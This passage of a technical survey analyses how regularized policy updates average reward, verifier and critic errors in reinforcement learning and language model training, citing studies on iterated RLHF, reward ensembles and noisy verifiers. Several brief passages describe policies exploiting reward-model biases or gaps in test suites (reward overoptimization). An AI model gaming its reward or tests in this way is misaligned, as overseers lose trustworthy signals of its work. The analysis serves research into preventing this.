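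The most relevant comparison for neural policies is with actor-critic methods, which train a second network, the actor, to represent the policy. Davey and colleagues changed the update but kept the evaluation method and all shared settings. One actor performed gradient ascent on the penalized objective, and another minimized the KL divergence from the exact solution to the actor. Both took 5,000 gradient steps per update. Their overall performance fell between StaQ's with $M = 1$ and with $M = 50$. A third actor, with an entropy bonus but no KL penalty, did worse than StaQ with $M = 1$.

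These results suggest that approximate updates keep some of the penalty's benefit but lose much of it. Both penalized actors beat the unpenalized one but did worse than a stack of 50 networks, which holds less than half the weight of the exact average. In a smaller test with three seeds, more gradient steps per update improved the actors' scores in some games, which is consistent with update errors causing the loss. The experiment does not show how much of the loss comes from errors that accumulated in the log-probabilities and how much from temporarily poor policies.

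Storing the networks added little time at this scale. A run on Space Invaders took 10.5 hours with $M = 300$, 9.6 hours with $M = 1$ and more than 13 hours with an actor. But 300 copies of a language model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, would occupy 4.2 terabytes, and the learner would have to run all of them to choose each token.

### Storing the labels instead of the networks

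*Policy as Data* proposes a way to keep the history without keeping old networks. Its algorithm, Regularized Dual Averaging Actor Critic (RDA2C), stores individual advantage estimates in a replay buffer, each with its state and action. In every round it adds new estimates, removes the oldest and fits one score network $Z$ to everything in the buffer by regression. The policy after round $t$ is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{Z}{\tau+\lambda/t}\Big).$$

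Under squared loss, the regression's best prediction for a state and action is the mean of the labels stored for them, so an error in one label can offset an error in another. Each fit uses the stored labels rather than the previous policy, so a poor fit in one round does not enter the next round's targets, though it can still affect which data the learner collects.

The regression's mean differs slightly from the one in the theory, because labels usually exist only for actions the learner took. Suppose the learner takes an action 90 times in one round, with an estimated advantage of −0.1, and 10 times in the next, with an estimate of 0.3. Dual averaging weights the two rounds equally, which gives 0.1, while the regression weights all 100 labels equally, which gives −0.06 and makes the action look worse than average instead of better. The paper's analysis accounts for this through a coverage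 coefficient, which is finite if the stored policies give every action some probability in the states that matter. Its bound also has terms for outdated labels, imperfect regression, bias in the critic and the limited size of the buffer. A longer buffer reduces the variance but contains older labels.

With labels from a standard advantage estimator, RDA2C beat PPO on six of eight simulated robot tasks and eight of twelve Atari games. A comparison with soft actor-critic (SAC) is more informative about averaging. SAC trains its actor toward a softmax of the latest Q-function, while one version of RDA2C trains its critic the same way but fits its policy to the stored history. With equal batch sizes and update frequencies, the two performed about equally well, so averaging past advantages brought no visible gain, either because it removed little error or because outdated labels canceled the benefit.

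### Fitting log-ratios to rewards in language models

In the one-step problem for language models, the regression methods described earlier use least squares to fit the log-ratio between the exact update and the current model $\pi_t$,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda} - \log Z_t(x), \qquad Z_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\big].$$

The learner has to estimate $\log Z_t$, the log-partition function, from a few responses per prompt. Kimi K1.5 and K2 replace $\lambda\log Z_t$ with the mean reward of the sampled responses. Huang and colleagues call this variant KimiPO.

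How good is the replacement? It is accurate when $\lambda$ is large. But if a model solves a problem 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, then $\lambda\log Z_t$ is 0.88 for $\lambda = 0.05$, and the mean reward is only 0.1. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, derive what the learner then optimizes. With unlimited samples and a sufficiently flexible model, the solution is

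$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \pi_t(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{\Delta(y)}{\lambda} - W\Big(\frac{c}{\lambda^2}\,e^{\Delta(y)/\lambda}\Big)\Big),$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is the reward minus the mean reward, $W$ is the Lambert function (the inverse of $w \mapsto we^w$), and the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The same policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t) - \frac{c}{2\lambda}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t), \qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

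The approximation thus adds a second penalty, which is heavier than the KL divergence on large increases in probability. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate $p$, its weight approaches $p(1-p)/2$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero, so updates remain limited even when the nominal penalty almost vanishes. In the example, one exact KL update would raise the success rate from 10% to nearly 100%, and the approximate update raises it to 90%. From a success rate of 1%, the approximate update reaches only 38%.

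Smaller steps help when there are few samples. Suppose the learner draws eight responses at a success rate of 10% and computes each response's baseline from the other seven. If only one response is correct, its log-ratio target should be 2.3, but the estimated log-partition function makes it 20. With the mean reward as the baseline, the target should be 18 and the estimate makes it 20. Xu and colleagues also bound the loss of reward from fitting each update. One term in the bound falls as one over the square root of the number of responses, and two others depend on the optimization error and on errors in the targets. These terms measure only the size of errors, so the bound cannot show whether errors in successive updates cancel.

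The formula implies that errors cancel less well under the approximate update than under the exact one. An exact KL update changes log-probabilities by $r/\lambda$ minus a term common to all responses, so a reward that is too high in one round offsets one that is too low by the same amount in another. The Lambert term is larger for responses with high rewards, so these errors no longer cancel exactly. The example with a 10% success rate shows this for two rare responses, one that always scores 0.5 and one that scores 1 in half of the rounds and 0 in the others. An exact update lowers both log-probabilities by 7.7 on average. The approximate update raises the first by 1.33 and leaves the second unchanged on average. It therefore favors responses with consistent scores over those with noisy scores, even if their true rewards are equal.

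On math reasoning tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the approximate method outperformed GRPO and trained stably. The two methods differ in their loss function as well as their penalty, so the comparison provides little evidence about averaging.

### What small gradient steps already average

An ordinary policy gradient learner has no moving reference, but its weights contain the sum of all its past steps. In REINFORCE with a separate logit for each response, an error $n_t(i)$ in the reward of response $i$ at step $t$ changes that response's logit by

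$$\alpha\,\pi_t(i)\,\big(n_t(i)-\bar n_t\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\bar n_t$ is the mean error under the current policy. The policy $\pi_t$ does not depend on the new error. If the error has mean zero given the past, so does its contribution to the logit, and contributions from different steps partly cancel.

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions whose values differ by 0.2. It starts with equal probability on each and estimates the gap at every step with a fresh error of typical size 0.4. If the step sizes add up to 10, the true gap raises the log-odds of the better action by about 0.9, regardless of the number of steps. The noise contributes about 1 if the learner takes four steps of size 2.5, but only about 0.1 if it takes 400 steps of size 0.025. Smaller steps therefore average the noise even without a previous-policy penalty.

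A fixed-reference penalty does not prevent this. For natural policy gradient with separate logits, one step of size $\alpha$ gives

$$\log\pi_{t+1} = (1-\alpha\tau)\log\pi_t + \alpha\tau\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \alpha\,q_t + \text{constant}.$$

This is the exact update for a learner with both penalties, where $\beta = 1-\alpha\tau$. For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the policy follows an average of about 1,000 past estimates, even though its objective has no moving reference. The contrast between the two penalties in the averaging theorems depends on the learner solving each maximization completely.

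A previous-policy penalty can therefore reduce noise only a little further when the learner takes one small step on each fresh batch. It can help more when the learner takes several steps on the same batch, because these steps repeat the same errors. If the 400 steps in the example used only 100 batches, four steps each, the noise would contribute about 0.2 instead of 0.1. With many more steps per batch, an unpenalized learner would approach the greedy policy for that batch. The penalty limits the effect of each batch's error on the log-odds to the error divided by $\lambda$, no matter how many steps the learner takes.

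Reusing batches is common in language model training because generating responses is slow. Xu and colleagues note that efficient systems generate large batches or sample responses while training continues, so the policy that produced the data is older than the one being trained. The penalty is more useful for averaging errors in such systems than in training with one step per batch, provided the errors differ between batches.

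## Reward model errors in language model training

Averaging removes only errors that change from batch to batch, but the rewards used to train language models often contain errors that stay the same. For example, a frozen reward model that misjudges a response gives it the same wrong score every time. The effect is easiest to see in the one-step formulation, which has no bootstrapping and no horizon factor.

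### Signal, systematic error and noise

Suppose that in round $t$ the learner receives the reward

$$r_t(y) = r(y) + b(y) + n_t(y)$$

for response $y$, where $r$ is the true reward, $b$ the systematic error and $n_t$ fresh noise. With exact updates, a constant $\lambda$ and no fixed-reference penalty, the log-odds of $y$ against another response $y'$ after $t$ rounds are

$$\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y')} + \frac{t}{\lambda}\big(\Delta r + \Delta b\big) + \frac1\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\Delta n_j ,$$

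where $\Delta$ stands for the value at $y$ minus the value at $y'$. The true difference and the systematic error both grow in proportion to $t$. Independent noise adds up to a typical size proportional to $\sqrt t$, so it fades relative to the other two. The ratio of systematic error to signal never changes. Since $\lambda$ divides all three terms, a heavier penalty does not change it either.

Averaging does not remove an error that a frozen reward model repeats in every round. Suppose two responses are worth 1.0 and 0.8, and the reward model overrates the second by 0.3. It scores them 1.0 and 1.1, so each round lowers the log-odds of the better response by $0.1/\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and the responses start out equally likely, the probability of the better response falls to 12% after 10 rounds and 0.7% after 25, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue.

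The table shows how often the better response is ahead after a given number of rounds when the gap between the two scores also has fresh normal noise each round, with a standard deviation of 0.4. It covers this reward model and one that overrates the second response by only 0.1.

| Rounds | Second response overrated by 0.1 | Second response overrated by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 69% | 31% |
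| 16 | 84% | 16% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

A learner that followed only the latest scores would stay at the percentages in the first row. Averaging helps if the systematic error preserves the ranking of the responses. If the error reverses the ranking, averaging hurts, because it reduces the noise that sometimes led the learner to the better response.

Noise also matters when two responses are equally good. If the reward model has no systematic error, the log-odds between them follow a random walk, whose typical size after 100 rounds is $0.4\times 10/0.5 = 8$. In more than half of all runs, one of the two responses ends up with over 99% of their combined probability. This makes the model's responses less varied without raising or lowering the reward.

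### Adding a fixed reference

Developers usually keep some penalty toward the base model. With both penalties, the derivation for an entropy bonus carries over, with the reference policy in place of the uniform one. If the learner starts from the reference policy, its log-ratio to that policy is a moving average of the rewards, divided by $\tau$:

$$\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac1\tau\,(1-\beta)\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\beta^{\,t-1-j}\,r_j(y) + \text{constant}.$$

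The systematic error contributes $(1-\beta^t)\,b/\tau$, which levels off at $b/\tau$. It can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{|\Delta b|/\tau}$, no matter how long training lasts.

With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the better response in the example ends at a probability of 0.27 instead of zero, apart from noise. If the base model preferred that response three to one, it would end slightly ahead, at 0.52. The noise in the log-odds settles at a typical size of 1.2, compared with 4 for the same $\tau$ and no previous-policy penalty.

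The cap on systematic error depends only on $\tau$, while a larger $\lambda$ removes more of the noise for a given $\tau$. The cap also limits the signal. Raising $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the probability of the better response from 0.27 to 0.45 when the reward model is wrong, but reduces it from 0.88 to 0.60 when the reward model is right.

### A loss that grows with the square of the error

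A fixed reference also changes how much a given error costs. Let $f$ be the error in the average reward that the policy follows, and let $\pi^*_\tau$ be the best policy for the true reward minus the fixed-reference penalty. Because the policy is the reference times an exponential of the reward, the learner's policy is proportional to $\pi^*_\tau e^{f/\tau}$. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, uses the fact that the loss of any policy in the penalized objective equals $\tau$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*_\tau$. In the one-step problem this comes to

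$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f] + \tau\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{-f/\tau}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\omega^2}{2\tau},$$

where $\omega$ is half the difference between the largest and smallest values of $f$. The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on the exponential of a bounded random variable.

In the example with $\tau = 0.5$, $\omega$ is 0.15, so the bound is 0.0225. The actual loss is 0.0224. If the reward model overrated the second response by 0.15 instead of 0.3, the loss would fall to 0.0056, a quarter as much.

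Averaging helps more when loss is proportional to the square of the error. With $\beta = 0.83$, it then leaves 9% of the loss from fresh noise, compared with 30% when loss is proportional to the size of the error. Averaging does not change the loss from systematic error.

However, these losses are measured in the penalized objective, which credits the learner for staying close to the reference. In the example, the expected true reward falls in proportion to the error itself, by 0.030 with the larger error and by 0.015 with the smaller one.

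*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound. If the estimated reward is never below the true reward, the loss is at most $1/\tau$ times the mean squared error on the learner's own responses. The algorithm keeps the reference fixed. After every round, it fits one reward function to all the rewards seen so far, adds a bonus for uncertain responses and solves the regularized problem again from the start. The averaging takes place in the regression, whose error typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$. Because the bound depends on the squared error, the total loss over $T$ rounds then grows at most like $\log T$, instead of the $\sqrt T$ that a loss proportional to the error would give. The sum of $1/t$ over 10,000 rounds is roughly 10, compared with 200 for $1/\sqrt t$.

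The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the function class and that the noise is independent with mean zero, so it excludes systematic error. Such error would reduce performance by the same amount in every round, and the total loss would grow in proportion to $T$.

Liu finds the same change of regime in multi-step problems. Once the error in the Q-function falls below $\tau$, the loss becomes quadratic in that error, and the number of samples needed for a loss of $\Delta$ is proportional to $1/(\Delta\max\{\Delta,\tau\})$ instead of $1/\Delta^2$. For $\Delta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.1$, this is a tenth as many samples. The reduction applies only when the penalized optimum is itself the goal. If the penalty is only a means of approaching the unpenalized optimum, $\tau$ has to be so small that the slower rate applies.

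### One score per response

The formulas so far assume that every response gets a score in every round. Language model training samples only a handful of responses per prompt, and a response of several hundred tokens almost never recurs word for word, so later scores of the same response can't offset the noise in the first. Errors can then offset one another only across different responses, which requires that training on one response also change the probability of others.

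*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this effect when the policy's logits are linear in fixed features. Response $z$ changes the logit of response $y$ in proportion to the probability of $z$, the reward of $z$ minus the mean reward, and the inner product of the two responses' feature vectors. Reward errors are therefore pooled across responses with similar features but not across responses with orthogonal features.

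*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models this more simply. It groups the responses to a prompt into a small number of reasoning modes, such as recurring solution paths, and tracks the probability of each mode. A mode comes up repeatedly even if no exact response does.

Part of a frozen reward model's error is common to all responses in a mode, and part differs from one response to the next. If the policy can only make the whole mode more or less likely, the second part averages out as fresh noise would, even though the reward model always gives the same response the same score. Averaging does not reduce the common part. For example, if the second part has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the learner samples 64 responses from each of two modes, the estimated gap between the modes has a standard error of only 0.09.

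However, training can teach the policy to distinguish between responses within a mode. If the overrated responses share some feature, such as a confident closing sentence, the policy can learn to produce that feature. An error that used to average out within the mode then becomes systematic. This is more likely because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, which may group responses much as the policy does.

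### Which errors recur

How much averaging can remove depends on the source of the reward.

| Source of the reward | Error that recurs | Error that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | All of it, for a given response | None, except across different responses |
| Model judge that samples its verdicts | The judge's own preferences | Randomness in each verdict |
| Automatic verifier | Wrong answer keys, missing tests | Time-outs and other random failures |
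| Reward model retrained each round | Labelers' biases, limits of the network, reused data | Errors due to the new sample of preferences |

A model judge is a language model that grades responses. If it samples its verdicts, it may grade the same response differently each time. Averaging over verdicts removes this randomness but not a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers. Rad and colleagues warn that AI-generated supervision can have systematic biases, although their own experiments do not use a model judge.

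*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes wrong reference answers from verifier mistakes in comparing a response with the reference answer. A wrong reference answer causes harm every time its prompt is used. According to the paper, better engineering can often fix verifier mistakes, and noise in practice is often not purely random.

### When a noisy verifier slows learning and when it reverses it

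Rad and colleagues study a verifier that accepts or rejects each response. Its true-positive rate is the probability that it accepts a correct response, and its false-positive rate is the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. The true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate is Youden's index, written $J$ in their paper and $D$ here.

Correct responses have a true reward of 1 and incorrect ones a true reward of 0, but their expected *observed* rewards are the rates at which each kind is accepted. The systematic error therefore shrinks the gap from 1 to $D$, and the rest of the error is noise that is independent for each verdict. Averaging leads to the correct responses if $D$ is positive and away from them if it is negative. With both error rates at 45%, $D$ is 0.1, and the learner needs about 50 pairs of verdicts before the accumulated gap is as large as the typical noise.

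The paper derives the speed of learning for GRPO with small steps. For a prompt on which the model's accuracy is $a$, and with one mode each for correct and incorrect responses, accuracy changes at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{D}{\sigma}\,a^2(1-a)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. A positive $D$ always leads to perfect accuracy in the end and a negative $D$ to zero. Rad and colleagues summarize this as noise changing the rate of learning but not its fate, as long as $D$ stays positive.

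The experimenters tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, to write Python programs. The training set had 10,239 problems and the validation set had 594. They used a test suite to check whether each program was correct, then flipped the results at random, independently for each response. Training took 1,410 gradient steps with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty, and they ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

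| False positives | False negatives | $D$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

As predicted, whether the model improved or declined depended on the sign of $D$. The model learned even when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs. As Rad and colleagues acknowledge, training stopped long before accuracy leveled off, so the experiment does not show that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged.

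At $D = -0.1$, accuracy collapses much faster than the theory predicts. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the formula gives a decline about 15 times slower than the initial improvement with a perfect verifier, yet the model lost more accuracy than it gained with the perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write longer responses, which the software cuts off and scores as zero. This would add false negatives and lower $D$ further.

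Rad and colleagues conclude from the two settings with $D = 0.3$ that false negatives do less harm than false positives. They connect this to their result for late training, where the error rate falls as $1/t^2$ without false negatives but only as $1/t$ with them. However, that result suggests that false negatives do more harm. The speed formula explains the measurement better. At 12.8% accuracy, $\sigma$ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning is 2.3 times as fast in the first case. The order reverses once accuracy exceeds 50%, so the advantage of false negatives may be specific to problems that the model usually fails.

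*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) similarly warns that swapping the two error rates in its own comparison changes the verifier's overall accuracy unless passes and failures are equally common. In its runs, the highest unit-test reward during training was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30% and 0.781 with both at 50%. All runs used the same random seed, so small differences mean little. A verifier with both rates at 50% gives no information about correctness, so the last figure presumably reflects what the model could already do.

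Independent flips average out better than any other kind of error, but real verifiers tend to fail on particular kinds of responses. Suppose that 20% of a model's programs are correct and pass 90% of the time, 0.8% exploit a gap in the tests and pass 95% of the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time. Overall, $D$ is 0.84, which looks excellent. But with exact updates and $\lambda = 0.5$, the exploiting programs gain 0.1 in log-odds relative to the correct ones every round and overtake them after 33 rounds. With a fixed-reference penalty, the exploiting programs overtake the correct ones only if $\tau$ is below about 0.016.

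Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the fixed reference. When they add such a penalty to their equations, accuracy settles above the base model's if $D$ is positive. If $D$ is negative, meaning the verifier is misleading, accuracy settles below the base model's, but the penalty keeps it from falling to zero. For example, a model that starts at 12.8% would end at about 5% by the moving-average formula with $\tau = 0.1$ and $D = -0.1$.

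### Retraining the reward model in each round

If developers collect new preferences and train a new reward model in every round, some of the reward model's errors will also be new. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this procedure under controlled conditions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model using a reward model fitted to preferences. Overoptimization occurs when the learned score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

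A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the preferences instead of people, so its score served as the true reward. The policy had 410 million parameters, and each learned reward model had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and a new reward model was trained on the labels. PPO then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a KL penalty of weight 0.0001. Almost all settings were run with eight random seeds.

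Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on all preferences collected over successive rounds, on only the latest 1,000, and on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Using all of them worked best. In the first round, gold scores turned negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the initial model. By the fourth round, they stayed positive at such distances with all three methods. The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

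They also tested averaging directly by training the policy on the mean score of all reward models so far, the quantity that a learner with a previous-policy penalty and exact updates would follow. Doing so brought no significant gain over using the latest reward model alone. Averaging the *weights* of the reward models did not help much either.

Several features of the experiment may account for this. Even if the errors of four models were independent, averaging would only halve them. The reward models also shared an architecture, a starting point and a labeler. Each was trained on responses from a different policy, so the older models had less relevant data about what the current policy writes. Averaging gives an outdated model the same weight as the latest one on every response, while a single model fitted to all the data can use each round's preferences where they are informative.

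With reward models of 160 million weights, the mean score did much better and came close to training on all the data by the fourth round. The errors of larger models may overlap less, but Wolf and colleagues did not measure this. They compared the distributions of learned and gold scores, which do not show whether one round's errors offset another's. The overlap could be measured by scoring the same held-out responses with all four reward models and subtracting the gold score from each result.

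Restarting the policy from the initial model every round was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the last policy, with the KL penalty toward that policy, the policy overoptimized in the second round and did not recover, with a mean gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. With the same method of sampling preferences, restarting gave improvement in every round. Starting each round from weights between those of the last policy and those it had started from gave steady but slower progress.

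This appears to be evidence against a moving reference, and the averaging formula does predict some difficulty. Suppose the true gap between the better and the worse response is 0.2, but the first reward model puts it at −0.3 and all later models are accurate. The running sum is −0.3, then −0.1, then 0.1, so it takes two accurate models to outweigh the error. A learner that restarts and uses only the latest model recovers with the first accurate model.

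The penalty weight was also only 0.0001, so an exact update on a gap of −0.3 would shift the log-odds by 3,000. The policy would never sample the better response again, and gradient ascent would have nothing to reinforce. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy after prolonged optimization, which is consistent with this explanation and with Huang and colleagues' concern about coverage. The result shows that continuing from an overoptimized policy is risky when there is almost no penalty, but not how a learner with a $\lambda$ near 1 would have done.

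### Averaging over an ensemble

An ensemble averages over several reward models at once instead of over rounds. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same preferences. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

How much the mean of $M$ models can remove depends on how similar their errors are. If the errors have variance $s^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is

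$$s^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging five models reduces the typical error to 77% of its original size, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it only to 71%. Errors from mislabeled preferences are likely to be strongly correlated, since all five models learn from the same wrong labels.

The experiments are consistent with this. Coste and colleagues also used a gold reward model with 7 billion weights, and in some runs they deliberately reversed 25% of its labels, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. They first optimized by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, for $n$ up to 12,500. Optimizing the ensemble's mean score led to overoptimization when 25% of the labels were wrong, but not when all were correct.

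Two rules that combine the scores more cautiously avoided overoptimization in both cases. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest of the five scores, and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of their variance from the mean. Suppose a response worth 1.0 gets that score from all five models, and a response worth 0.8 gets 0.8 from four of them and 2.3 from the fifth. The second response has a mean of 1.1, so averaging ranks it higher. Its lowest score is 0.8 and its mean minus half the variance is 0.92, both below 1.0, so either cautious rule picks the better response.

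Averaging over rounds cannot do this, because a running sum does not record how much the scores differed. It also does not reduce the error when the same ensemble scores every round, since the mean error of the five models is then systematic. According to the closed form, a learner that scores each round with a different member of the ensemble would, after exact updates, act on the average of all five while running only one reward model per round.

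With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a KL penalty toward the initial model. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of performance. A learner with a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered its final gold score. This matches the trade-off in the moving-average formula. A large $\tau$ caps the effect of both the errors and the true reward, so reducing the errors first allows a smaller $\tau$.

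### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on a learner that follows the exact policy gradient, with no KL penalty.

The most familiar harmful error is a top score for a bad response, which the learner will eventually exploit. A middling score for a bad response can also do harm. If the bad response is initially more likely than the best one, the policy may concentrate on it and then stall there because, as Huang and colleagues explain, the gradient scales with each response's probability.

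Other errors are benign. A response that scores below the policy's initial average loses probability, and how far below it scores usually matters little unless it is in fact the best response. Errors on very unlikely responses also have little effect, but only for a limited time. The proof requires the initial probability of these responses to be exponentially small in the length of training. With feature vectors of length 1, one unit of training time and an error of 1, that probability has to be below about one in a million to keep the policy within a total variation distance of 0.01 of where it would be without the error.

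An error can even speed up training when it gives an unfairly low score to a fairly good response that is much more likely than the best one. With a correct score, the policy shifts toward the fairly good response, which delays its progress toward the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by the error can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. Their simulations use true rewards of 1 for the best response, 0.8 for the fairly good one and −1 for the rest. When the 0.8 is lowered to −1, the policy moves directly toward the best response.

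These categories change when the learner uses exact penalized updates, which multiply the odds between two responses by a factor that does not depend on how rare they are. Overrating a rare response is then no longer benign, as the exploit in the verifier example shows. The beneficial error still saves time, but much less. With $\lambda = 1$, a best response that starts out 100 times less likely than the fairly good one overtakes it after 24 rounds with correct scores, and after three rounds with the unfairly low score. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds.

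Shang and colleagues tested the idea on instructions with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and gave either half the reward for each constraint or the full reward only for satisfying both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint far more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial rewards but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially satisfied the two about equally often, both schemes tended to work.

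They also asked whether one can predict how well a reward model works in training. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three runs per combination, and used a separate reward model as the true reward. The usual measure of quality is ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model scores the preferred response highest. A modified version ignored wrong rankings if all the worse responses scored below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ranking accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

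## Critic errors in language model training

A frozen reward model makes the same errors throughout training, but a critic's errors can differ between iterations, as the averaging theory requires. Developers retrain the critic on every new batch of responses, and the quantity it estimates, the expected reward under the current policy, changes as the policy improves. Averaging the critic's errors would still leave any bias in the reward itself.

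### Values that change with each token

In the token-level problem, each token leads to exactly one next state. If the only reward $R$ comes after the last token and $\gamma = 1$, the Q-function of a token is the value of the text that includes it, and the token's advantage is the change in value:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $V$ is the probability that the current policy reaches a correct answer. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a response to a math problem that wrongly claims an equation has only one solution. The claim lowers the probability of success by 0.99.

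The number of tokens $T$ replaces the horizon factor. If a learner always picks the token with the highest estimate, and every estimate is within $\delta$ of the optimal value, it loses at most $2\delta$ per token and $2\delta T$ in total. If the critic also bootstraps from each token to the next, with an error of $\delta$ each time, the errors accumulate and the bound grows to about $\delta T^2$. These bounds are too loose to be useful for long responses. With 8,192 tokens, the limit during Wang and colleagues' math training, $\delta$ must be below 0.00006 for even the smaller bound, $2\delta T$, to be less than the largest possible reward. Tracing how a critic error changes the policy update is more informative.

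### From the critic to the advantage

Let $e_t$ be the critic's error at state $s_t$, so its estimate is $\hat V_t = V(s_t) + e_t$. The estimated change in value is then off by $e_{t+1} - e_t$. Since $e_t$ is the same for every token the model could choose at $s_t$, it does not affect how those tokens compare. The next state's error, $e_{t+1}$, depends on the chosen token, so it acts as the evaluation error $\epsilon_k$ does in the averaging theorems.

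PPO usually looks further ahead than one token. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the value changes from the current token to the end, with declining weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{j=0}^{T-t}\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}^{\,j}\,\delta_{t+j}, \qquad \delta_i = \hat V_{i+1} - \hat V_i \ \text{ for } i<T, \qquad \delta_T = R - \hat V_T .$$

The parameter $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the penalty weight $\lambda$. Collecting the terms that contain critic errors shows that they change the estimate by

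$$-e_t + (1-\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}})\sum_{j=1}^{T-t}\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}^{\,j-1}\,e_{t+j}.$$

At $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} = 1$ the sum vanishes, and the estimate is simply $R - \hat V_t$.

In an example with three-token responses, the prompt has a true value of 0.5. The first token is A or B with equal probability, which moves the value to 0.8 or 0.2, and the second token doesn't change it. The critic estimates a value of 0.6 for the prompt and 0.5 after A, and is right everywhere else. For a correct response that starts with A, the estimated value changes are −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} = 1$, they add up to 0.4. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}} = 0.5$, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the weighted sum is 0.1. If the response is incorrect, the last change is −0.8, and the two sums are −0.6 and −0.15. The table gives the average over correct and incorrect responses.

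| $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$ | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Gap | Standard deviation for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| True values | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.60 | |

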